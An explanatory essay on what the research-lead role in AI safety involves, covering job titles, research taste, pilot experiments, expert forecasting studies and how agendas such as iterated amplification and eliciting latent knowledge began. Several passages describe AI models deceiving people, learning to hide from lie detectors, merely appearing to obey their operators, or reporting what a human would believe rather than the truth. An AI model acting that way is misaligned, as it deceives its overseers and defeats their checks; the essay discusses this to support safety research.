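# The research lead in AI safety: what the role requires and whether it limits the field

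## What is a research lead?

AI safety is research that tries to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the technical work concerns alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do not pursue goals their developers and users never wanted. A research lead decides what a piece of that research will be about. The lead comes up with ideas, discards the weak ones, works out what to do when results arrive, and usually directs other people's work on the remaining ideas. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, called the role one of the field's key talent bottlenecks. The opinion is mainly that of Adam Gleave, who founded and runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI; his two co-authors drafted the essay from conversations with him. Whether he is right depends a good deal on who counts as a lead, and people in the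 field have used the term for rather different jobs.

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, employ safety teams. *AI safety technical research*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also names academic groups at MIT, Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests what AI systems can do, work on safety too, as do independent researchers, who have no employer and often live on grants. 80,000 Hours estimated that in 2022 only about 300 people were working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. The field has grown quickly since.

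### Where the term comes from

The distinction comes from Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021), a page of advice for alignment researchers. Shah, who now heads the safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, sorted the jobs in technical alignment into research leads, who come up with the projects, and research helpers, who carry them out.

Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022) brought the distinction to a wider audience. Rogers-Smith acknowledged copying almost all of his list of roles from Shah, but he called the helper a "research contributor", and that name stuck. According to the guide, leads add value mainly by choosing good projects and leading them, while contributors do so mainly by carrying projects out quickly. Nobody can separate the two activities completely, so a lead needs some skill at execution and a contributor some judgement about how to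 proceed. 80,000 Hours, which thanked Rogers-Smith for his help, used the same two terms. So did yams (a forum name), Jones and colleagues (2024) in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, which lists the distinction first among the earlier schemes it compares with its own. They work for MATS, a programme that trains newcomers under experienced mentors.

In an essay posted on 14 March 2024, Gleave defined a research lead as "someone who generates (and filters) research ideas and determines how to respond to results", crediting Shah for the terminology. In Rogers-Smith's list, leads choose and lead projects. Gleave divided the choosing into generating ideas and rejecting some of them, and he added deciding what to do next when an experiment gives an unexpected result partway through a project.

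His wording doesn't mention other people, so a lone researcher could fit it. But he expects leads to end up supervising junior researchers, and 80,000 Hours includes managing a team in its one-line description of the role. People in the field therefore usually understand the job to include directing others, even if some leads have nobody to direct.

### Who decides what

A project on lie detection might start with a suspicion about language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Before a model produces a word, it computes long lists of numbers. Somebody suspects that these numbers look different when the model is about to state something false that it has the information to recognise as false. If that is right, a small program could read the numbers and raise an alarm.

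The research lead is the person who had this suspicion, or who picked it out of a dozen others. She thinks it is worth pursuing because a company could run such a detector on a model in daily use, and because two weeks of work should show whether the idea is hopeless. The research contributor then builds a collection of true and false statements, trains the detector on it and tries it on several models. The contributor makes many decisions about code, data and what to run overnight, and the lead may never hear of most of them.

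Suppose the detector does very well on the test statements but also flags the model whenever it writes fiction. The lead has to decide what that means and is responsible for the decision, even if the contributor spotted the problem first and has strong opinions about it. The data may have lacked stories, and adding some will fix the problem. The detector may instead have picked up a signal for "this sentence is untrue" that has nothing to do with deceiving anyone, in which case the original question was the wrong one. Or the result may be bad enough to end the project.

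In a university the lead may be a professor. Rogers-Smith treats professors as research leads who also teach classes and mentor the graduate students working on their agenda. But if a fourth-year doctoral student had the idea and decides what to do about the stories, while the professor comments once a week, the student is the project's lead, whatever her official title.

A research manager has less say over the research than the title suggests. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, says his job is mainly to talk with the programme's researchers and their mentors, keep the researchers productive and help the two groups communicate. His colleague Jeffrey Heninger is involved in many projects but is not the main person driving them. In the lie detection project, the manager would be the one to notice that the contributor has been stuck on the same bug for nine days without telling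 the lead.

The founder of an organisation creates it and decides who will fund it and whom it will hire. In small safety organisations the founder is often also the research lead; yams and colleagues found that most small labs grew up around one person's vision, with a team to help pursue it. Gleave founded FAR.AI, but in April 2026 the organisation advertised for a *Research Lead* (2026) to develop an agenda, build a team around it and stay close enough to the work to write code and run experiments. The lead can also direct millions of dollars in grants to outside researchers who extend the agenda.

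### Empirical and theoretical leads

The lie detection project is empirical because it consists of experiments on existing models. 80,000 Hours describes a spectrum from such work to theoretical research, which uses concepts and mathematics to study how future systems might behave and what would make them safe. The worry about lying also has a theoretical version. A future model might know things that no human can check, in which case nobody could assemble the true and false statements needed to train a detector. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, is about roughly this problem, and 80,000 Hours gives it as an example of theoretical work.

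Gleave says an empirical lead has to program well enough to run and judge experiments, while a theoretical lead needs stronger mathematics. Rogers-Smith says the theoretical lead mostly thinks and writes, and perhaps programs a little. The result may be a theorem, a new mathematical framework, or more philosophical reasoning that uses mathematics as one way to tell whether anyone has solved the problem.

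Empirical and theoretical leads differ more in how they respond to results than in the tools they use. The empirical lead learns within weeks that the detector goes off at stories. The theoretical lead gets a counterexample from a colleague, or can't complete a proof, and has no experiment to settle whether the line of thought matters. Because theoretical work gets so little feedback from reality, Rogers-Smith asks for more research taste (the ability to judge whether a question is worth pursuing) in those who lead it and puts special weight on a strong knowledge of alignment.

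Theoretical leads also have fewer people to lead. As of May 2022, Rogers-Smith listed only one organisation with posts for theoretical contributors, the Alignment Research Center. 80,000 Hours later mentioned some work at Anthropic and a group at Google DeepMind, and guessed that most such contributors were in universities, for example as doctoral students. A theoretical lead may therefore meet Gleave's definition without directing anyone.

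### What job titles reveal

When Rogers-Smith wrote his guide, DeepMind hired Research Scientists and Research Engineers, titles that nearly matched lead and contributor. DeepMind expected only scientists to lead projects, but an engineer could lead one after persuading a manager and some collaborators that it was worth doing. OpenAI and Anthropic did not make this distinction and used the title Member of Technical Staff.

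In July 2025, Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, said that large models had ended the old distinction between engineering and research. As evidence, it said that engineers were authors on all the company's papers, often as first author. The current version, *Shape how AI meets the world*, repeats the point about papers and tells engineers that they will have as much input into the company's direction as anyone else. An outsider therefore can't tell from an Anthropic job title whether its holder chooses research questions or works on questions chosen by others.

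Google DeepMind has moved part of the way towards the same practice. In February 2025 its safety team invited applications for separate Research Scientist and Research Engineer roles. By 2026 the team thought of both as "member of technical staff", with some people leaning towards science and others towards engineering. But Google was still using a formal title in July 2026, when it advertised for a *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026).

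FAR.AI uses job titles differently again. Its Research Lead mentors Members of Technical Staff, a title that Anthropic gives to leads and contributors alike but FAR.AI gives to the people a lead directs. A job advertised as "Research Lead" also may not be the role in Gleave's sense. Palisade Research's *Research Lead* advert lists desirable extras that include structuring complex research programmes with clear milestones and working across engineering, policy and communications teams. A person could do all of that for a programme that somebody else had thought up.

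### Leading a project and originating an agenda

The lie detection project might keep four people busy for six months. A research agenda is much larger. It is a connected programme of questions and methods that could occupy several people for years, with a reason to expect that the answers would make AI safer. Reading a model's knowledge off its internal numbers could be an agenda, and the lie detector would be one project within it. Other projects might cover how such detectors fail as models grow more capable, or whether a model could learn to hide from them. A lead can take the lie detector project from someone else's list and run it very well without ever originating an agenda.

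Many real posts fit that description. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a former mathematician mentions being the research lead for the language model track at Timaeus. The whole organisation works on applying one body of mathematics, singular learning theory, to alignment and to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). In April 2026 it considered hiring another research lead to work on the same theory. Someone who leads a track there presumably makes many of the decisions in Gleave's definition, about which ideas to try and what to do with the results, but within a programme whose foundations are settled.

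In his essay, Gleave uses "research lead" for both and calls research leads in general a bottleneck. His definition, read literally, includes anyone who has research ideas, chooses among them and changes direction based on the results, as the person running the lie detection project does. But a few lines later he writes that skill at developing research agendas is what really distinguishes leads, and the people he describes as few are those "who can develop a compelling new agenda". One of these groups may be several times the size of the other. The field could have enough people to run projects but too few to originate agendas, or the reverse.

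Rogers-Smith kept the groups further apart. He thought most people would agree that anyone able to become a lead who sets good, novel agendas should do so, and he called this a high bar. His examples of people who had cleared it were Paul Christiano, known for theoretical work on alignment, and Chris Olah, known for interpretability. His guide applies the plain title of research lead much more widely. It includes a count, from April 2022, of ten people without doctorates whose work fitted the label best and who seemed clearly worth funding. By the same account, most empirical leads had doctorates, so there were probably more than twenty leads in all. The guide has no count of people who had originated agendas, but he evidently did not reserve "research lead" for a handful of founders of new directions.

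### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

Much of the evidence about what employers want uses different terms, which come from MATS. In their 2024 report, yams and colleagues sorted researchers into three types by their strengths, drawing on 31 interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others.

Connectors are strong conceptual thinkers who link experimental work to theory. Most can design and run experiments, but they choose which ones to run based on their own high-level models of the problem. The report's examples include Christiano and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Iterators are strong experimenters who work in fast, efficient cycles, using each result to shape the next attempt. Ethan Perez is the central example. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work communicating and managing people and projects. MATS describes its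 research managers, Filan and Heninger, as Amplifiers.

The MATS types describe how a person works, while "lead" describes what that person decides, so Connectors and Iterators don't correspond exactly to research leads and contributors. New Iterators are roughly contributors, since they may be content to work on something because they have heard that it is useful. But yams and colleagues describe older Iterators as more discerning and ambitious, and they credit experienced Iterators, along with Connectors, with generating ideas. Some Iterators come to lead teams and some never do. Olah is the clearest example of an Iterator who is also a lead. Rogers-Smith chose him as one of two models of the lead who sets a new agenda, and the MATS report lists him as an Iterator, next to Neel Nanda and Dan Hendrycks.

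An Amplifier can hold a senior post, and even run a team, while someone with stronger research taste chooses its direction. A Connector with no track record may have plenty of ideas but no one willing to work on them. Experienced researchers fill most lead roles, but the report warned that abilities tend to converge with experience and that these researchers often did not fit neatly into one type.

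The types have also shifted a little since 2024. In its follow-up, based on 23 interviews from late 2025, MATS described Connectors as people who create entirely new research paradigms, which is narrower than the 2024 description and closer to originating an agenda. When a reader asked how well the earlier report had held up, a MATS team member replied that the types still seemed fairly solid, but that AI companies now wanted something more like a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with extreme research taste. That comes close to describing an empirical research lead. An employer who wants experienced Iterators and doesn't need another Connector may well be short of leads, though not of people with new agendas.

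## What does the work consist of, and what skills does it take?

Gleave defines a lead as someone who generates research ideas, filters them and decides how to respond to results. Gleave and colleagues single out developing and evaluating ideas as the skills the role needs. But responding to results can take much longer. A lead can think of an idea and reject it within a day, while an idea that survives produces months of results, and the lead has to decide what to do after each batch.

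Neel Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* shows the imbalance clearly. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and had supervised more than twenty papers when he wrote the piece, splits a project into four stages. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, she runs quick experiments until she knows enough to ask good questions. In understanding, she tests particular hypotheses. In distillation, she reduces the findings to a few claims and defends them to sceptical readers. Most of the generating and filtering of ideas happens in ideation. The other three stages consist largely of responding to results, although new ideas keep turning up and the lead has to choose among those too.

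### Generating ideas

Experienced researchers have little trouble coming up with ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to submit one research idea each within ten days. Only 12 already had one, and the other 37 thought of one on the spot. On average, they ranked their idea at about the top 43% of those they had worked on before, so an expert can produce an idea of ordinary quality in a few days. Chris Olah writes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that someone who takes brainstorming seriously will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try.

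Better ideas seem to depend heavily on knowing what other people have built. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) recruited 24 experts to work on eight problems in AI development, mainly to compare them with AI models. The experts wrote no code. They described each experiment in words, an AI coding agent carried it out and reported back, and the experts decided what to try next. A lead and a contributor divide their work in much the same way. An AI model compared the experts' final solutions with the published literature and classed 20% as known recipes with adjusted settings, 72% as new combinations of published components, and 8% as changes to the structure of a component. None contained a component new to the literature. The experts had fixed problems and only 40 hours of computing time on one chip, which favours recombination over invention, but many safety projects have tight budgets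 too.

Building the lie detector from the previous section took two kinds of knowledge. The lead knew from machine learning that a small program can sometimes read information off a model's internal numbers. Without knowing this, she might have proposed a detector that nobody knows how to build. She also knew from alignment why anyone would want to catch a model lying, and which lies would be dangerous. If she had known only machine learning, she might have built a detector of factual mistakes, which is useful but has little to do with deception.

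Some of the advice Olah collected from other researchers is about what to do with an idea before testing it. Andy Matuschak warned against carrying out an idea as soon as it looks feasible, because he often finds a deeper version if he waits. Boaz Barak looks for problems that isolate the main obstacle in a field, even if solving them wouldn't sound impressive. For the lie detector, that might mean dropping the plan to cover several models and kinds of lie, and testing only whether a detector trained on one kind of lie can recognise another.

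### Filtering ideas

Most research ideas fail, and a lead who finds out late that an idea won't work has lost months. Jacob Steinhardt's *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018) describes a method for finding out early. Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, had made little progress for over a year before he adopted it. Afterwards he finished a project every four months on average, though he attributes some of the improvement to other changes.

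Steinhardt's rule is to start with whatever part of a project yields the most information per unit of time. He used to begin with the easiest part, which was pleasant, but when he reached the hard part he often hit an obstacle that made the whole plan unworkable, and the easy work was wasted. Beginning with the hardest part isn't always right either, because it may take a very long time.

In one of his examples, a project succeeds only if two tasks both succeed. The easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while the hard one takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If the researcher starts with the easy task, there is a 10% chance that it fails and she can skip the 240-minute hard task, which saves her 24 minutes on average. If she starts with the hard task, there is a 60% chance that it fails and she can skip the 30-minute easy one, which saves her 18 minutes on average.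 So she should do the easy task first. But if the hard task took only two hours, starting with the easy one would save just 12 minutes on average, and she should start with the hard one.

This assumes that she discovers a failure only at the end of a task. If she could discover it at any moment, Steinhardt ranks tasks by their failure rate, −ln(*p*)/*t*, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes. In the original example, the rate is about 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 for the hard one, which reverses the order. The order hardly matters when the rates are this close, and nobody can estimate such probabilities precisely. Steinhardt sorts them into rough groups.

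He saves more time by quickly checking every task before finishing any of them. Before preparing a large dataset, he would download a few thousand examples and read some by hand. If one component is hard to build, he may first substitute an unrealistic version, such as one that uses information the real system would not have, to see how well the whole system could work at best. For the lie detector, the lead could write 200 statements, instruct a small model to lie about half of them, and try the simplest detector she can think of. If it fails on these instructed lies, she has little reason to expect success with subtler ones.

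### What a pilot is worth

Such a pilot saves time. Suppose, for illustration, that a full project takes six months and one idea in five succeeds. A lead who carries every idea through to the end then spends 30 months per success on average.

Now suppose she first gives each idea a half-month pilot, which lets her recognise 80% of the bad ideas and never leads her to reject a good one. For every 100 ideas, the pilots take 50 months. All 20 good ideas and the 16 bad ones she missed become full projects, and these 36 projects take 216 months. In total, she spends 266 months to get 20 successes, or about 13 months each.

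She could instead improve her taste, so that 40% of the ideas she picks would succeed. Without a pilot, she would then spend 15 months per success. With the same pilot, 100 ideas would take 50 months of pilots and 312 months of full projects (40 good ideas and 12 bad ones), or about nine months per success.

| Cost of one success | No pilot | Half-month pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of ideas succeed | 30 months | 13 months |
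| 40% of ideas succeed | 15 months | 9 months |

The pilot saves slightly more time per success than doubling the success rate does, and a lead who already has one of these advantages gains less from the other. The pilot saves nearly 17 months per success at the lower success rate but only about six at the higher one.

The assumption that she never rejects a good idea is optimistic. But if she wrongly drops a quarter of the good ones, a success still takes only about 16 months. She would have to drop roughly 70% of them before she did worse than with no pilot. She can tolerate these mistakes because ideas are plentiful in this example, so she can try another good one later. In a theoretical field with two or three promising lines of thought, wrongly abandoning one would do much more harm.

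She also has to decide what counts as passing. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI agents designed small pilot experiments and fixed a pass mark for each in advance. Four of the pilots tested the same claim about language models. Three had a pass mark of five percentage points and passed, while the fourth had a pass mark of eight points and failed. Yet all three AI reviewers thought all four results supported the claim. A lead who looked only at whether a pilot passed would have rejected a good idea in one case out of four.

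Engineering or mathematics becomes indispensable at the pilot stage. A success takes 13 months if somebody can build the pilot in half a month, but nearly 21 if the pilot takes two months. A lead can hand much of the building to a contributor, but she still has to know what a quick version could leave out without making the result meaningless.

A theoretical lead can't run an experiment of this kind, but Steinhardt describes equivalents: looking for a counterexample, solving a simplified version of the problem, or simulating a process before trying to prove something about it. Suppose the lead hopes to prove that A implies C by showing that A implies B and B implies C. If she finds a case where A is true but B is false, that route fails, even though A may still imply C. Finding such a case quickly takes mathematical skill, and so does noticing that other routes depend on the same false step.

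### Responding to results

The lie detector in the previous section did well on the test statements but then flagged the model for writing fiction. The lead has to decide whether to continue, change course, stop or write up what she has.

She should first check that the result is real. Training the same system twice, with different random starting values, usually gives slightly different scores. If the detector's score varies by two points from run to run, a new version that scores one point higher may be no better. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. They also typically changed one thing per experiment, so they knew what had caused a difference.

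She also has to know what stage the project has reached. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should be testing a hypothesis when they are still exploring. They feel bad about having no clear next step, though it's normal not to have one at that stage. In his example, a researcher starts with a very broad question about what changes inside a language model when a company trains it to chat. After enough quick experiments, the researcher might arrive at a testable hypothesis, such as that the model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that closes the user's turn. He advises people to keep asking, while they explore, whether they are learning enough for the time they spend. Once they reach the understanding stage and are testing a hypothesis, they should also ask whether what they learn is relevant.

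The lie detector project has reached the understanding stage, because the lead has two explanations to choose between. Either the training data contains too few stories, or the detector responds to untruth instead of deception. Nanda designs experiments by imagining that a hypothesis is true and working out what else would follow. An untruth detector should go off when the model accurately quotes someone else's false claim, and stay silent when the model misleads a user with carefully chosen facts. A deception detector should do the opposite. The contributor could test both cases in a day or two. If the detector responds to deception, the lead continues and adds stories to the training data. If it only responds to untruth, she changes course, perhaps by training a new detector on misleading statements that are literally true.

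Stopping is harder to get right, because one failed experiment usually rules out very little. Steinhardt points out that someone who has tried an approach and failed may have tried 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. He therefore asks why the attempt failed, to avoid repeating the mistake in another form. He once spent months on a series of approaches before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out from what he knew after a couple of weeks. He doesn't stop just because he has lost enthusiasm. When he feels pessimistic, he tries to show that the approach can't work, and if he fails, he often becomes more hopeful.

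A lead may also stick with a research direction for too long. Olah lists this attachment among the common failures of taste, and notes that many researchers came to their direction more by circumstance than by choice. He suggests taking a week or two every year or two to list the most promising directions and ask which one to choose if starting from scratch.

Writing up a result is part of the research. Nanda advises the people he supervises to start writing a month before a conference deadline, because writing exposes gaps in the argument and missing experiments. Sometimes they have to return to an earlier stage, which he considers normal. He also warns against planning a project around getting into a conference, because researchers then tend to choose questions that look good and evidence that reviewers will like.

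Clear writing also matters at the start of a project, when a lead has to explain a plan to the people who might fund it or work on it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score short research proposals and then discuss their disagreements in pairs. One of the two had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements, and both found the text confusing in another 6%, so almost a quarter of the disagreements had nothing to do with the merits of the research. An AI model had written the proposals, so the figures might differ for human authors.

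### What research taste consists of

When people in the field explain what makes someone good at these decisions, they usually mention research taste, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Olah defines it roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Nanda also includes noticing which odd result deserves a closer look, designing an experiment that separates two explanations, and picking out the findings worth telling. Jaffe and Sherburn divide taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. They test only design and interpretation, with the problem fixed in advance, so a researcher may do very well without ever having chosen a good problem.

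Nanda's account of where taste comes from is more useful to someone who wants to acquire it. One ingredient is intuition, a quick sense that an idea is promising or a waste of time. Another is a deep understanding of the subject, which lets a researcher give reasons for an intuition or discover that there are none. A third is a strategic picture of which problems matter and what others have already tried. He adds conviction, the belief in a direction that keeps people working through a run of bad results.

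Conviction is an odd item on this list because it isn't a form of judgement. A lead who has it without the other ingredients will spend longer on a bad project. Nanda warns that people generally become confident well before their intuitions become reliable. He wants researchers to act with confidence from day to day but to step back regularly and ask whether they should still be working on the project.

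With the lie detector, the lead's intuition might be that the stories are the most interesting result so far. She would use her understanding of how models represent text to arrive at the explanation that the detector responds to untruth. With her strategic picture in mind, she would remember that a company can't use a detector that flags every novel. A colleague with strong intuition who was weak in the other two skills might spend two months on an interesting study of how models write fiction.

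Nanda thinks people learn taste more than they are born with it, though slowly, since a researcher may wait months to find out whether a problem was a good choice. Olah's five exercises are mostly ways to get more verdicts, if less reliable ones, in less time:

- Write down a list of research ideas, have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones on which the two of you still disagree after reflection.
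- When somebody else tries an idea that you once had, compare the result with what you expected.
- Interview other researchers about how they choose problems and what their larger picture of research is.
- Read the history of science and ask why some researchers pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored.
- Work out where your own taste, and that of the people around you, has been wrong in the last few years.

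Rating ideas and watching other people try them mainly train intuition. Interviews and history add to the strategic picture. The last exercise is meant to counter a weakness of the first, which is that a mentor and a student from the same circle may share the same mistakes.

Some researchers who replied to Olah distrusted mentors. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas that everybody called useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov told junior researchers not to listen to established ones, then noted that this warning could apply to his own advice. Olah saw much truth in Szegedy's remark but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored their mentors and failed are seldom asked for advice. He also suspected that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own agenda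 from the start.

### Whether an idea will work and whether it would matter

A lead who says that an idea is good may mean that the project will probably succeed, or that its success would make AI safer. The lie detector's theory of impact, the account of how it would reduce risk, requires that a company runs it on its models, that the models don't learn to evade it, and that somebody acts when it flags a lie. If any of these is false, even a detector that works perfectly may lead to a good paper without making AI safer.

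In the earlier example, a lead with a pilot spent about 13 months per success. If only one success in four would matter for safety, she spends about 53 months per success that matters. Doubling her success rate from 20% to 40% would cut this to 36 months, while doubling the share of successes that matter, from a quarter to a half, would cut it to 27. So a lead who already runs good pilots gains more from judging importance better than from judging feasibility better. Pilots also help her less with importance, because a half-month experiment can show that a detector works but not that a company will ever use it. To judge that, she has to rely on argument and her knowledge of alignment.

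Reviewers tend to rate research ideas highly when they find them exciting. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, experts scored written ideas for novelty, excitement, feasibility and overall quality. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but less than 0.1 with feasibility. The reviewers apparently gave little weight to whether anyone could carry the idea out. A lead who chose ideas this way would need a very good pilot study to test whether they were feasible.

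The AI safety researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues disagreed over both judgements. In 23% of disagreements, they had different expectations about facts, such as how widely a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, or differed in how they combined them into an overall preference. An experiment could settle some disputes about technique, but not a dispute about how much a small chance of an important result is worth.

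### How accurate experts are

Few studies have compared experts' predictions with what happened. The most direct is *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 45 pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules, and removed the results. They then asked 25 NLP experts which idea in each pair had done better on a set of standard tests. The pairs covered five topics, including alignment, and five experts judged each pair. Of these experts, 68% had published on their topic.

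The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When Wen and colleagues kept only the best-performing expert for each topic, accuracy rose to 60%. But they chose those experts by their scores on the same pairs, so 60% overstates their accuracy. The experts didn't agree very strongly. On average, they sided with the majority of their group 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins. An AI system that the team trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs got 64.4% right.

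Wen and colleagues describe the 45 pairs as a challenging subset. With so few pairs, the true accuracy of a majority vote could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%. The experts spent nine minutes on each judgement, worked from summaries and couldn't test anything. The ideas also came from published papers, so researchers had already discarded many hopeless ones, and the test didn't measure how well a lead can reject those. But the finding does count against the belief that experts can tell which of two respectable ideas in their own field will do better.

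In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out. Expert reviewers scored the finished projects, and Si and colleagues compared these scores with those that other reviewers had given the ideas beforehand. For the 19 ideas that came from human experts, the average scores on a ten-point scale barely changed for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, though the overall score fell from 4.6 to 4.0. For individual ideas, however, most of the correlations between the scores before and after were weak. The reviewers judged the human ideas fairly well as a group but were poor at predicting which would turn out well. Some of the weakness in the correlations must come from using different reviewers the second time, and 43 projects is a small sample.

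People have done better on other kinds of question. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), human participants given a packet of evidence forecast advances in AI-related science, and were right on 73% of yes-or-no questions and 67% of multiple-choice ones. Predicting whether something will happen may be easier than predicting which of two specific methods will score higher. Later tests on machine learning ideas do not settle the matter because they measured only AI models (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026; Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, 2026).

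In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked experts to predict the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The experts got about 20% right, which isn't comparable with a coin toss because many questions required a number or an explanation. They also rated how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they rated unpredictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated highly predictable. If safety researchers can tell equally well which outcomes they can predict, a lead can save pilots for the experiments she is unsure about.

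In AI safety itself, the only evidence is on whether researchers agree with each other. Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. When the researchers first scored the proposals, their preferences matched each other's 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. After they had discussed the proposals in pairs, agreement was 68% for judgements they made with strong confidence. This figure compares researchers from different pairs, so they had not simply persuaded each other. Agreement rose to about 80% where a researcher had also scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. But nobody carried out the projects, and researchers who agree may all be wrong, particularly about whether a result would matter.

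None of these studies tested experienced leads on their own projects, which they know far better than a stranger's summary. But if a lead were only as accurate as the best experts in the study by Wen and colleagues, her taste would save much less time than her pilots. Suppose she chooses between two ideas, each with a 20% chance of success, and picks the right one 60% of the time when only one would work. Her success rate rises from 20% to about 23%, and the average time per success without a pilot falls from 30 months to 26. The half-month pilot alone reduces it to 13 months. Even if she always chose correctly, she would succeed only 36% of the time, because in most pairs both ideas would fail. To reach the 40% in the earlier example, she would have to choose from more than two candidates or begin with better ones.

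## How did new research agendas in AI safety begin?

A lead can test a project with a half-month pilot, but a research agenda takes years to test. Its founder may have little to show for much of that time. Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Owain Evans, and a group around Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland started agendas that other researchers took up and were still pursuing in 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started one earlier than any of them and later largely gave it up.

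### Paul Christiano: supervising work that nobody can check

Developers train AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the models' answers. TIME counts Paul Christiano among the technique's principal architects. The technique works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and Christiano wanted a way to supervise models whose work is too long or difficult for any person to judge.

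His proposal was iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into ten easier ones, gives these to ten copies of a weak but trustworthy model, and combines the answers. This team is slower than the model alone but can answer harder questions. Developers then train a new model to produce the team's answers in one step. The person now works with ten copies of the new model, and developers train another model to imitate that stronger team. The first model trained this way stands in for one person with helpers, the second for 11 people, the third for 111 and the sixth for 111,111. In each round, the person judges the work with help from the previous model, which they already have some reason to trust.

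The scheme relies on the hope that people can break any task into pieces that one person can do. Ought, a nonprofit which had Christiano on its board, called this the factored cognition hypothesis.

In 2017 Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of what machines can learn from data, and joined OpenAI. He had already worked with MIRI on mathematical problems and had been blogging about his ideas on alignment since about 2014. Christiano (2018) gathered the main posts into a sequence for the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and remarked that the informal intuitions might matter more than the scheme. That same month he published a small demonstration on algorithmic puzzles with Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris.

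Critics responded quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, doubted that many weak, safe pieces would add up to something both powerful and safe. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* addresses a different worry, that a model might learn only to appear to do what its operator wants. It proposes training the model to explain its actions in as much detail as anyone asks for, thoroughly auditing some explanations at random, and severely punishing the model for any that seem subversive.

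Christiano himself found another limit, which he described in an interview with Filan (2021). Nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by splitting the question into smaller ones, because somebody has to go and look. A model picks up a huge number of such facts in training, so it may contain information that a person with weaker assistants can't reconstruct. He then considered using training to produce a reference manual, chosen by how well people could predict data with its help. But what a model learns may take the form of a billion numbers, which would be hopeless to put in a written manual. That left him with the problem of translating between how a model represents the world and how a person does.

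The problem of getting truthful answers about the information inside a model became the research agenda called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a model runs a security system and predicts what the camera will show. A thief holds a photograph of the untouched room in front of the lens, and the model's internal numbers contain evidence of the trick. Its trainers want to add a reporter, a component that answers questions using that internal information. But instead of an honest reporter, training could just as easily produce one that gives the answer a person watching the screen would believe. Both reporters give the same answers in every case that people can check, so they get the same score.

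By then Christiano had left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He told Filan that his method was to invent a simple case in which every known technique fails and the AI kills everyone, design an algorithm for that case, and then look for a case that defeats the new algorithm. He had mostly written code until a year earlier, but now he worked on theory at a whiteboard. He thought he would probably know by the end of 2022 whether the theory was making progress.

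Outsiders could easily join in. After Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu published the problem in December 2021, ARC invited anyone to propose a solution and looked for counterexamples to the proposals. It received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem, and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. By late 2025 Christiano was head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Jacob Hilton was running ARC, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Arb Research's review of technical safety work in 2025 still listed extracting models' hidden knowledge as a separate line of research, with ten people named under it.

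### Chris Olah: reading algorithms off a network's weights

Olah wanted to know how neural networks do things that no programmer can write a program to do. A network that recognises images consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the signals from the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive. Suppose a researcher knows that one neuron responds to wheels and another to windows. If both have strong positive weights to a third neuron, she can guess that the third one detects cars and then test the guess. Olah calls such a group of linked neurons a circuit.

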